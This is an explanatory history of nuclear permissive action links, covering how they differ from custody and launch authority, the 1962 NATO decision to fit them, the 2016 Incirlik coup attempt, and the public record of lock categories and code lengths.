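# Permissive action links and the threat actors they were designed against

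## What a permissive action link does and does not do

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States ordered its first PALs in 1962 for weapons in Europe, mainly because allied troops could reach those weapons. Later locks and related devices were designed against other threat actors (the people, groups or states that a control is meant to stop), namely disobedient American officers, terrorists and thieves. A PAL makes a weapon useless, or at least slow to use, for a holder who lacks the code, but it does not remove the weapon from that holder's possession.

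A permissive action link (PAL) separates having a weapon from being able to use it, even when the weapon is in another country. Some people who fear the misuse of AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, cite PALs for this reason. They want locks that would stop the chips from working without authorization.

### Custody, authority, authentication and the lock

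Talk of a president who carries "the nuclear codes" runs together four things that the American system keeps apart.

Custody, or possession of a weapon, does not include the right to use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines custody as responsibility for controlling nuclear weapons, for moving and transferring them, and for access to them. The difference between custody and the right to use a weapon is clearest in NATO, where American units hold weapons that allied units would deliver. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a manual chapter the Department of Defense has since replaced, describes the wartime sequence. NATO commanders give the allied unit its mission, American commanders authorize the American unit to hand over the weapon, and the handover happens only after a valid order has come through both channels. Even then, the American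 unit keeps custody until it has an order releasing the weapon for use, though the transfer and release orders normally arrive together.

Launch authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons, and in the United States it belongs to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or legislators. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command". The chairman gives advice and helps confirm that the order is real.

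Authentication proves that an order came from someone entitled to give it. The president does this by reading a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025) that this code only confirms that the speaker is the president, although many people mistake it for a launch code.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines a PAL as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that precludes arming or launching until someone inserts a prescribed code or combination. The device checks only the code. It cannot determine whether the president gave an order or whether the person entering the code is authorized to have access to the weapon. A PAL would therefore stop a crew that had a genuine order but no code, and would not stop a thief who had stolen the code.

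The Department of Defense once made much the same distinction. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) divided control of nuclear weapons into two elements. Command and control covers the president's direction of nuclear forces through established command lines, including authority and authentication. Use control includes the permissive action link.

### From the order to the unlocked weapon

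Suppose the president decides to launch Minuteman III missiles from their silos in the United States. A duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president answers from the card (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, *Right of Launch*, 2020). The center then turns the order into an encrypted emergency action message. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is only about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. The center could send it within a minute of hearing the order.

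Launch crews of two officers receive the message seconds later. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with the authentication codes in the message. A match means the order is genuine. They enter the number of the strike plan into their computers and unlock the missiles with codes from the message, which they did not have before it arrived. At the appointed time, each crew turns its keys, which casts one vote to launch. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch them. The missiles can leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives. In Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, an officer who manages the codes compares enabling a missile, which comes before the launch vote, to cocking a pistol.

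It is less clear than most accounts suggest whether the code in that message opens a PAL in the strict sense. Knight-Boyle writes that the message carries codes for both missiles and warheads. Blair and colleagues, one of whom had worked as a safety and security engineer on strategic nuclear weapons, write that crews unlock the PALs on silo-based and submarine warheads before fitting the warheads to their missiles. In their account, the lock that remains at launch is on the missile. The official terminology fits their account better. In 1996 the Department of Defense listed the PAL among the features of a warhead, and separately listed a "Positive Enable System" that requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch. In both accounts, the people beside the missile must wait for a code from outside.

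A bomb's PAL code acts on the weapon itself, enabling its pre-arming circuitry. In the Department of Defense's usage, pre-arming sets up a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will begin the sequence that leads to a nuclear detonation. To detonate an unlocked bomb, someone must still arm and drop it, and on many designs a sensor must also detect the motions of a real flight before the arming circuit will work.

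### The lock among guards, partners and screeners

The Department of Defense treats the PAL as one part of use control, the measures that "allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". These measures consist of design features, operational procedures, security, and safety rules. The department's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility that something will happen, without absolute assurance. In 1996 the department described a PAL's coded inputs as a way to *delay* a deliberate unauthorized act while making authorized use easier.

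The delay a permissive action link provides is useful only if guards use the time to recover the weapon. The security standard in the Department of Defense's handbook requires them first to deny unauthorized access to the weapon and, if they fail, to take any action necessary to regain control of it immediately. A lock that holds for an hour may be ample at a base with armed troops nearby, but it is much less useful when nobody knows where the weapon is.

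Guards mostly watch for outsiders. The two-person rule addresses people with authorized access by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Both people must have passed screening and must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Screening starts with a background investigation and a medical evaluation. An official also reviews the candidate's personnel file and qualifications and conducts an interview. Evaluation continues for as long as the person has the job.

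Each of these measures compensates for weaknesses in the others. Two people can conspire, but screening makes it less likely that two willing conspirators work the same shift. If screening misses someone, that person still needs a code held elsewhere to arm a weapon.

### Deliberate acts and accidents

All of this concerns deliberate acts. The Department of Defense defines deliberate unauthorized use as any of three results of malevolent acts: a nuclear detonation that the president did not authorize, a violent reaction of the high explosive that could lead to one, or the theft of a nuclear explosive. Theft counts even if the weapon never detonates. A PAL does not affect the theft itself, only what the thief can do next.

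Hardware separate from the permissive action link guards against accidents. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) treats errors and inadvertent acts as safety matters, and reserves use control for acts that are both deliberate and malevolent. Designers work to numerical safety limits that the Department of Defense publishes. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In a credible accident, such as an aircraft crash or a fire aboard ship, the limit is one in a million.

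Stronglinks and weaklinks provide much of this protection. A stronglink is a switch that keeps electrical energy from the firing system until it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses. A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate. It fails early under heat or damage, so that a fire disables the weapon before its protective barrier fails.

A stronglink's pattern has to differ from anything that lightning or static electricity might produce, but it does not have to be secret. A PAL's code does, because the person standing at the weapon must not know it. The two devices are easy to confuse because the department itself likens the stronglink to a combination lock.

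The goal of preventing deliberate misuse predates PALs. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the department's four standards had not changed in substance since 1960, two years before the first order for PALs. One of the four already covered deliberate arming and launch. The recent revision mainly addressed digital threats, and the fourth standard now covers unauthorized access by physical or digital means.

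### Always, never and civilian control

According to the Department of Defense's handbook, insiders speak of an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must go off every time it is properly called on and must not explode in any other circumstances. A measure that helps with one of these demands can hurt the other, which is known as the always/never dilemma. A PAL helps with "never", but it also creates a new way to fail at "always", because the code may not reach the people who need it. The Department of Energy calls failure on that side "denial of authorized use", and its definition includes unauthorized acts that only make a weapon seem not to be working.

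In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand to these two, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than they control ordinary ones. Their main example of tension among the three is predelegation, which gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the 1950s for cases in which an attack left no time to obtain a presidential decision.

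Predelegation serves the "always" requirement well, because an enemy who kills the president or cuts communications from Washington has not prevented a launch. But a commander who is to act when cut off must already have everything a launch requires, so a PAL whose code is held elsewhere would defeat the purpose. Such a commander could also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. This weakens both the "never" requirement and civilian control. Feaver and Geers see an argument on the other side, since the president writes the conditions, can make them as narrow as he likes, and can take charge again once communications return. That argument is reasonable in principle, but it depends on commanders keeping to the conditions when nobody can check.

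Some measures guard against unauthorized launches without making authorized ones less reliable. The voting system for Minuteman missiles stops a single rogue crew from launching and lets other crews override one that tries to block an authorized launch. Wiese reports that screening aims to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered.

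### Reach and lack

The value of a PAL therefore depends on who is trying to misuse the weapon. An analyst can assess it by determining, for each threat actor, what the actor can reach, what the actor still needs, and whether the lock keeps the actor from getting it.

In the American missile force, a launch crew can reach the controls and the keys, but when real codes are in use, the coded switch also requires a code that the crew lacks. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin noted in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that the planners who put coded switches on missiles based in the United States had the launch officers in mind, and that senior officers had access to the code numbers. A switch that stops a captain may therefore not stop a general, who is a code holder, meaning a person or headquarters that has the unlock code.

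A person who can reach a weapon may still not know how to bypass its lock. The Department of Defense restricts a category of information, "Sigma 14", that covers the vulnerability of weapons to deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass their protections. People with access to it may not serve on a two-person team that could reach a weapon, which keeps this knowledge separate from physical access.

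Requiring a code does not protect against a saboteur who only wants to keep a weapon from working when the president orders its use. The saboteur needs access to some part of the weapon or its supply chain, but does not need the code.

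## NATO allies and the order of 1962

Bellovin described allies as "the original motivation" for PALs in slides from 2004. By the summer of 1960, some allied pilots in Europe stood alert beside jets that already carried complete American weapons. The pilots were trained to use these weapons and lacked only permission. American custodians on the airfield were responsible for making them wait for it.

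### How American warheads reached allied units

NATO accepted American nuclear weapons because it was short of soldiers. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a strategy of answering all but the smallest attacks with nuclear weapons, expecting this to take less money and manpower than maintaining large armies. Late in 1954 it extended the policy to NATO to make up for conventional forces that the allies had not raised. Under NATO's plans from 1956, its commander in Europe was to count on using tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war.

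In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellites, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered the NATO allies a stockpile of nuclear warheads on their soil. The United States would keep custody of the warheads and, if war came, release them to NATO's supreme commander for allied units to use. Host countries would build the storage sites and protect them from outside attack, while Americans looked after the warheads inside.

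The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made this awkward, because it barred any person, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Act referred to possession and transfer but did not contain Dulles's word, "custody". NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that nobody could obtain a weapon, or information about one, without authorization or an act of force. The definition did not specify how much force, so, read literally, one guard whom a thief would have to overpower was enough.

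In 1958 Congress let the government give allies the nonnuclear parts of nuclear weapons and more information about their design, but it still barred allies from possessing the weapons. Defense officials had testified that the nuclear parts would stay apart from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the whole nuclear program, repeated that assurance to the rest of Congress.

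### Parts, keys and guards

The assurance more or less held for slower weapons. Crews of the Honest John rocket and the eight-inch howitzer expected hours of warning, so their warheads stayed in storage. If the American commander let a crew mount a warhead during a crisis, the American custodian withheld a part the warhead needed to explode. This part was the nuclear capsule on older designs and an arming plug on newer, sealed ones. The custodian inserted it only after receiving and authenticating an order.

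A PAL works on the same principle, but withholds a number instead of a part. The number can be sent to the weapon in time from a headquarters hundreds of miles away, so it does not have to be kept nearby, as a plug does, within reach of whoever overruns the site.

Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey were on high alert and carried their warheads all the time, so removing a vital component would have delayed a launch too long. The United States and each host country controlled the missiles through a dual-key arrangement, under which neither could use a weapon without the other's consent. The launch panel needed two keys. An American custodian held one, and an officer of the host's missile unit held the other. The Defense Department maintained that an American veto over the launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. But the American key was at the launch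 site, so rebels who captured the custodian would have captured the key too.

Weapons on aircraft were even harder to control. General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO's forces and American forces in Europe, decided in January 1960 to put NATO strike forces on quick-reaction alert with complete weapons aboard allied planes. The practice began in July. In each allied squadron he judged capable, two aircraft stood ready to take off within 15 minutes. An American had to control each weapon until its release, which in practice meant guarding a parked jet.

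Officials and legislators disagreed about whether the law allowed American nuclear weapons to be loaded on allied aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson held that loading them already created joint possession, so Congress would have to change the law first. Representative Chet Holifield, then the Joint Committee's acting chairman, thought a guarded aircraft on the ground was similar to a guarded bunker. But once it took off, in his view, the United States had given up the weapon, which the president had no authority to do before fighting began. The State Department answered that no armed aircraft would take off until an attack was imminent, and that the president could release weapons at that point. It also resisted Anderson's proposal to write joint possession into the law, arguing that this would limit the government's freedom of action.

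### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, led by Holifield, inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Its report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. The members called American custody "fictional" and seriously doubted that the alert procedures were lawful. They also complained that Norstad's decision had taken effect before anyone told them about it.

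Holifield repeated the charge in September 1962 at a closed meeting with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was about to succeed Norstad (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). He told Lemnitzer that the United States had technical custody of the weapons, as the law required, but had for practical purposes handed them to friendly nations and kept only a token. Committee members had found that Americans at one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

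The members also doubted that some of the host governments would last. Turkey's army had overthrown the elected government in May 1960, half a year before the visit. The subcommittee opposed plans to put 15 Jupiter missiles at five sites there because the sites were vulnerable and the country unstable. It suggested submarines with Polaris missiles instead. Holifield had visited a Jupiter base in Italy and thought it highly vulnerable as well. In January 1961 he asked the administration to hold back an agreement on nuclear cooperation with Italy, citing possible coups and a shortage of American custodians, among other reasons. Eisenhower sent the agreement to Congress anyway, three days before leaving office.

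France became a concern later. Holifield met Lemnitzer shortly after gunmen fired on President de Gaulle's car. Holifield said he feared that chaos would follow de Gaulle's rule and that the next leader would sympathize with Algerian terrorists or the Communists.

These fears involved several kinds of threat actor. An allied government might order its troops to use a weapon without American consent. Part of an allied army might seize one, which Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". Spies or saboteurs might get into a base in a country with a weak government or a strong Communist party. A government or a rebel colonel would have had trained crews, suitable aircraft and probably far more soldiers than the American detachment, but neither could take the code by force at the base if it was kept elsewhere.

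Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who advised the committee, had proposed in 1960 that weapons carry an electronic device with its master control in American hands. The subcommittee recommended PALs for all weapons in NATO Europe. It also wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, and American vehicles and equipment for evacuating or destroying warheads without the host country's help.

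State Department officials suspected that the committee's members had found what they hoped to find in Europe. The committee certainly had strong preferences, since it seemed to trust only Britain to host land-based weapons. But its factual claims about alert aircraft and missiles were sound, since the Defense Department itself had described much the same arrangements to Congress. Its view of the risk of a coup was a judgment based on one recent example, in Turkey, and considerable apprehension.

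A lock could not settle the committee's legal complaint, because the Act prohibited possession, which a PAL leaves unchanged.

### A thousand warheads before the locks

In May 1961 Kennedy let deployments of nuclear weapons for American forces continue but held back further weapons for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about the security of weapons assigned to allies and halted their deployment until plans for PALs were under way. Kennedy lifted the freeze in April 1962, in an order that also told the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, to develop and produce PALs for those assigned to allies.

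Bundy and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the decision to Holifield and senior members of his committee on 1 May. According to an official's record, the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), the United States had placed about 500 warheads in Europe for allied forces before the freeze, some for strike aircraft and some for battlefield weapons. The United States now planned to send about 1,000 more, which Gilpatric broke down into 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defense. He said that roughly 1,580 warheads would be in position for allied forces to use by 1 July.

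Kennedy attached conditions. Only lower-yield versions of two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) could go to allied forces, and no two-stage weapon could sit on an alert aircraft, American or allied. The government would review all deployments as it settled its strategy for NATO. Turkish strike aircraft would receive no nuclear weapons for the time being. Installing PALs would have top priority, first on the Jupiters and then on other systems.

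The exclusion of Turkish aircraft is consistent with the subcommittee's fears but only partly addressed them, because the Jupiter program in Turkey continued. That may help explain why the Jupiters had first priority for locks.

Holifield asked about the technical difficulties of installation. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, expected work on the Jupiters to start later that summer and to finish by the end of the year or the following fall. Bombs for strike aircraft, and the Sergeant and Pershing missiles, would come afterward. Gilpatric confirmed that the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks did. Until the locks arrived, the United States would have to rely on the guards, plugs and keys that the subcommittee had found inadequate. By September, a new inspection had found much better security and more careful selection of American custodians.

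Gilpatric defended the timing mainly as a matter of keeping promises. Washington had sold the allies aircraft and missiles that needed nuclear warheads, which he admitted was the wrong order, and he argued that withholding the warheads would look like bad faith. He also argued that the United States could not deny allied troops nuclear weapons when the Soviet forces facing them had their own.

Senator Henry Jackson replied that this was proliferation, whatever the administration called it. He thought it would hurt the chances of an agreement to keep nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union's satellites and, eventually, from China. Bundy feared a different kind of proliferation. He said that without a single nuclear position, NATO might break up into a series of national nuclear forces. This is a good argument for sharing nuclear weapons under American control, but a weaker one for sending them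 without locks, unless a delay of a year or two would have driven allies to build their own.

A committee staff member asked whether the government would publish its custody arrangements for alert aircraft. The answer was that it had done so in general terms, but that more detail would be undesirable until PALs made American custody more effective. The administration therefore had its own doubts about how effective that custody was, even while defending it as lawful.

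On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy lifted some of the restrictions so that NATO could load its alert aircraft with weapons he had withheld.

### What Wiesner thought a lock could do

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to find out how quickly the government could lock the weapons in Europe and how much it would cost. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Wiesner's reply of 29 May and the order that Kennedy based on it. Wiesner pointed out that the choice of weapons to lock depended on the purpose of the locks, and he listed four possible purposes in order of technical difficulty.

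The easiest task was to protect weapons from a single psychotic individual. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already did this at least in part, and that the available locks would add "probably decisive" protection. That is plausible, because someone acting alone beside a guarded weapon would probably have little time and few tools.

He ranked the legal and political requirements of American control next. His review did not cover whether a lock would satisfy them, so he did not try to resolve the dispute between the Joint Committee and the administration.

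Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle was harder, because the troops would have the weapon and know how to use it, and might be under attack and out of touch with headquarters. Wiesner wrote that the locks would "certainly deter" them, but a determined unit with enough time might still have found a way past a 1962 lock.

The hardest aim was to keep a weapon unusable after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it by force. Wiesner did not think the available equipment could fully achieve this. Doing so would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He recommended research on this idea, which anticipated later measures against seizure.

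This last aim covers both Holifield's rebel colonel and an allied government that decides to keep the bombs. Either might hold a weapon for days and bring in engineers to work on it. The locks of 1962 would have delayed them but might not have stopped them. Wiesner was therefore offering Kennedy a partial remedy for the danger that had prompted the idea. He was much more confident in the locks against a lone psychotic or troops who would normally obey orders.

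Wiesner nevertheless recommended moving fast if Kennedy wanted locks. Prototypes existed, and production could begin almost at once. Most bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number, while other weapons would get simpler devices for the time being. Only the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that troops might take close to the front, had no suitable hardware. He reported that people now generally agreed the equipment was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable.

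The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the cost and completion date of five options:

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost ($ million) | Cost in fiscal year 1963 ($ million) | Installation complete |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick-reaction alert (four per squadron) | 2.9 | 2.9 | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | 8.1 | 7.8 | October 1963 |
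| III | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, including those for British systems in Britain | 10.2 | 8.7 | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III, plus American weapons deployed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems based in Britain | 15.2 | 10.7 | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | 23.4 | 10.7 | August 1964 |

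Wiesner considered these sums small and concluded that Kennedy could decide purely on policy. Timing mattered more than cost, because even the narrowest option would take a year, and the United States had already withdrawn the Jupiters from Italy and Turkey by June 1963.

### Why Kennedy locked American weapons too

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying PALs for all nuclear weapons that it had sent or would send to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He had chosen option V, which cost more than twice as much as option III, locking every weapon assigned to allied forces, and would take eight months longer. Option III would have been enough if allies had been the only concern.

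Option V made American soldiers a threat actor as well. A lock on an American unit's weapon could still keep an enemy or a mob that overran the unit from using it, but it also kept the unit from firing it without an order. Kennedy had been trying to establish that kind of control since he took office. In April 1961 he had approved a new NATO policy based on a review that called for conventional forces strong enough to hold off a Soviet attack. The review also recommended telling local commanders not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defense, without authority from the president or someone to whom he had delegated it. A desperate commander could disobey that instruction, but a lock made doing so much harder without the code.

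There was also a diplomatic reason to lock American weapons, since locking only allied ones would have shown that Washington distrusted its allies. In his order, Kennedy told the secretary of defense to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. Holifield complained in September that officials at the White House and in the State and Defense Departments kept insisting on uniform treatment. His example was the rule on two-stage weapons, which had left American alert aircraft without hydrogen bombs because the government did not want allied aircraft to have them.

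Holifield's committee had wanted locks before the administration did, and its subcommittee had recommended them for all weapons in NATO Europe, but the committee now thought the order went too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that locks might cause needless delay on American ships and in other places where the United States had sole control of the weapons. The committee also wanted some operational experience with the devices before the government put them on every type of weapon.

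Lemnitzer agreed with him, arguing that an explosion in a nuclear war could destroy the headquarters that held the codes or cut its links with the troops, leaving American units with weapons they could not use. He warned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that with a device rushed into service, "we can be disarmed in effect". This is a clear example of the always/never dilemma, which the locks had made worse for the units that the United States trusted most.

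Wiesner had tried to answer this objection in advance by arguing that any headquarters able to transmit an order to fire should be able to transmit a number with it. In an emergency, the government could also give the numbers to American custodians in the field, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. That would work in a crisis that built up slowly, but not for a unit that lost contact before anyone had decided to release the numbers. It would also mean that the custodian beside an allied aircraft held the code within easy reach of the people the lock was supposed to stop.

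The armed forces set about testing whether the numbers that opened the locks would reach the weapon sites. Lemnitzer (1962) described the work to Bundy in September 1962 in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*. The Joint Chiefs had submitted a schedule for installing the locks on 11 August. American headquarters in Europe was to send unannounced practice release messages down the chain of command to the sites and report what went wrong. A separate study would trace the communications from every nuclear site back to the headquarters. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks the highest national priority.

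The program seems to have fallen behind schedule. In June 1965, ten months after the completion date Wiesner had given Kennedy, President Johnson directed that weapons for NATO commands in continental Europe should have PALs at the earliest practicable date, starting with those on alert. By then there were many more weapons to lock. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had told NATO ministers in May that the United States had over 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe and planned to add about 1,800 within a year, which would bring the total to about twice what it had been in January 1961.

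The prospect of locks helped make that growth possible, since Kennedy did not resume deployments for allied forces until PALs were on the way. Whether the locks made Europe safer overall therefore depends on what he would have done without them. If he would have kept the freeze, the PAL program put more weapons within reach of allied troops. But if Gilpatric was right that existing promises left little choice, Kennedy would have sent the weapons anyway, and the locks were a clear gain. The second case seems more likely, because the warheads were deployed before the locks.

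The order applied to weapons for NATO. Missiles based in the United States were a separate matter, and their locks came later.

### American bombs in Europe today

The missiles, artillery shells and air-defense warheads of the 1960s have left Europe. Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?* reports that about 100 B61 bombs remain, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All have PALs. The number is an outside estimate from 2023, because the official figures are secret.

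Some of these bombs are for allied aircraft and some for American ones. In Italy, Italian crews would deliver the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi, and American crews the 20 to 30 at Aviano. Only American aircraft would deliver the 20 to 30 bombs at Incirlik in southern Turkey, but Turkey does not allow the United States to station the aircraft there permanently. In a crisis, the aircraft would have to fly in and collect the bombs, unless the United States had already moved them elsewhere.

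Majnemer separates positive control, the power to authorize and enable the use of a weapon, from negative control, the power to prevent its use. A PAL gives the United States sole positive control but gives the host country no negative control. The old dual-key missiles gave the host a physical veto because they could not be launched without the host officer's key. With today's bombs, a host has to rely on agreements and its ability to obstruct.

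The agreements vary. Italy wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, and in January 1962 it obtained a written understanding that the Italian and American governments must both agree before anyone uses the weapons stored there. In 1968, West Germany negotiated only a limited right to consultation. Under NATO's published policy, a nuclear mission needs approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France, as well as authorization from the American president and the British prime minister.

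A host government whose own pilots would drop the bombs can order them to stay on the ground. If American crews would drop them, the host would have to close its airspace or block the movement of American aircraft and personnel. Majnemer doubts that hosts would necessarily be willing or able to do that to the United States.

### Incirlik in July 2016

Turkey once closed the airspace around Incirlik, a base where American bombs were stored, though for a different reason. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government, and tanker aircraft from Incirlik refueled the plotters' F-16s. As the attempt collapsed, the Turkish authorities closed the airspace and cut off the base's outside electricity, so the Americans there relied on generators for about a week. The authorities also arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on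 suspicion of helping the plotters.

In 1960 Holifield had feared much the same thing, a military revolt involving a base with American nuclear weapons in a country he thought unstable. The episode tested the assumption that the host's officers would help to protect the site. A senior officer on whom the Americans depended had come under suspicion of joining the coup, and his forces were already inside the perimeter. The PALs were not tested, since nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs.

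If the plotters had gone after the bombs, they would have had to overcome the American guards and break into the storage vaults, and they would still have lacked the codes. By 2016 the locks were also far better than the ones Wiesner had described. But American forces would have had to recover the bombs at a base without outside power, in a country whose armed forces were fighting each other.

A PAL offers even less protection against a host government that refuses to let the bombs leave, because such a government does not need to arm them. In 2016 the Turkish authorities needed only a few hours to stop flights at Incirlik, including any that might have taken the bombs away.

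## How the lock works

The locks on the bombs at Incirlik descend from a device developed in 1960 by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the nonnuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says it was originally called a "prohibited action link". The mechanism is still secret. Bellovin never had a security clearance, and after much library work and several freedom-of-information requests he wrote that he knew nothing definite about how PALs work. More is public about the length of the codes, how crews enter them and what happens after a wrong entry, enough to work out roughly whom each version could stop.

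### The first hardware

The weapons laboratories described a prototype in January 1961 that had a receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that a crew could reach. The receiver interrupted circuits needed for arming and completed them only when it received the right coded signal. Crews using early PALs plugged separate coding equipment into the lock on the warhead, according to Sandia's history page *1960s*.

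Some bombs could not easily be fitted with a lock of this kind. According to Wiesner's memorandum in the White House papers, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a stopgap for them, a mechanical combination lock that would cover the socket for the arming plug. The plugs would go into "self-destruct safes", as would the plugs for eight-inch shells and short-range missiles such as the Honest John.

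Using such a bomb therefore required both a plug and a combination. The safe defended against attackers who overran the site, since they would presumably find the plug ruined when they broke in. The combination lock could also stop someone who already had a plug, such as a custodian of the safe, if that person did not know the combination.

Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into the electronics of every future weapon, so that the option of using the lock would always exist. He also recommended improved devices to replace the combination locks. Replacing them must have taken far longer than he intended. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and half of all PALs in 1981 were mechanical combination locks.

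### From category A to category F

Much of the public detail about later locks comes from a government list of models in service. The President and the Bomb (2018), an online document library, dates the list to 1975, but the list is probably a few years newer because it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The list covers categories A, B and D and the combination locks. Other published accounts add categories C and F. Category C is the most doubtful, since most accounts omit it and it may have been only a late model of B.

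| Lock | Code | Main features | Weapons on the government list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Five digits (three or four on some early models) | Mechanical tumblers | Nuclear demolition charges, artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | One code of four digits | Electromechanical switch, which crews opened with portable equipment | Pershing missile |
| Category B | One code of four digits | Entry from the cockpit; limited tries on later models | Four types of bomb and the Walleye glide bomb |
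| Category C | Six digits | Limited tries | Not listed |
| Category D | Six codes of six digits, any of which permits arming | Separate codes for different groups of weapons | Later B61 bombs, Lance missile, two types of artillery shell |
| Category F | Twelve digits | At least partly electronic; disables the weapon after too many wrong tries | Not listed |

Entering the number from the cockpit was valuable for aircraft on alert. If a crew can unlock a bomb only by plugging equipment into it, they have to do so before takeoff, and the pilot then has a working weapon for the whole flight. With a category B lock, an aircraft could take off with its bomb locked and receive the number in flight. The lock could therefore keep a pilot who took off without American permission from using the bomb, a danger that had worried Holifield's subcommittee.

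The B-1 bomber lacked this equipment, so the PALs on its bombs had to be unlocked before an alert aircraft took off, and a separate coded switch prevented the crew from using the bombs without authorization. The Department of Defense lists a similar "Code Enable System" as a feature of the weapon system, not of the warhead. Because the switch is in the aircraft, it can stop the crew but not a thief who removes an unlocked bomb.

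Category D locks accept six codes, which lets headquarters release some of the weapons in a region without sending a separate code for each. If every weapon opened to the same number, releasing one artillery shell would release all of them. Giving each weapon its own six-digit number would mean sending 600 digits to release 100 weapons. With several codes per lock, planners can assign one number to every weapon in the region and another to, say, a single battalion's missiles, and headquarters can open either group with six digits. Unlike a single shared code, this guards against a unit that has a genuine order for some weapons and wants to use others as well.

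Bellovin says PALs also respond to codes for testing, disarming the weapon and changing the codes. The ability to relock a weapon is useful because people who have seen the code will still know it. Once they have opened the lock, it provides no protection until someone closes it, and if they might misuse the old code, someone must also change it.

### The arithmetic of guessing

The time per try and the number of tries allowed on a real lock are not public. Suppose, for illustration, that a try takes ten seconds and that a lock with limited tries allows ten.

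| Length of code | Possible codes | Time to try them all, with no limit | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | About 28 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | About 116 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | About 317,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

A four-digit lock with no limit on attempts is adequate against a lone intruder whom guards will reach within minutes. In ten minutes the intruder could try 60 codes, which gives a 0.6 percent chance of finding the right one. The lock is much weaker against a rebel unit that holds the base for two days, because the unit could try every code in that time and would need only about 14 hours on average to succeed.

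Adding digits to the code gives the guards more time because the code takes longer to guess. With a limit on tries, a government that keeps a stolen bomb for years gets no more guesses than a thief who has it for two minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) includes limited tries in its basic description of the modern PAL, although it still describes the lock's purpose as delay.

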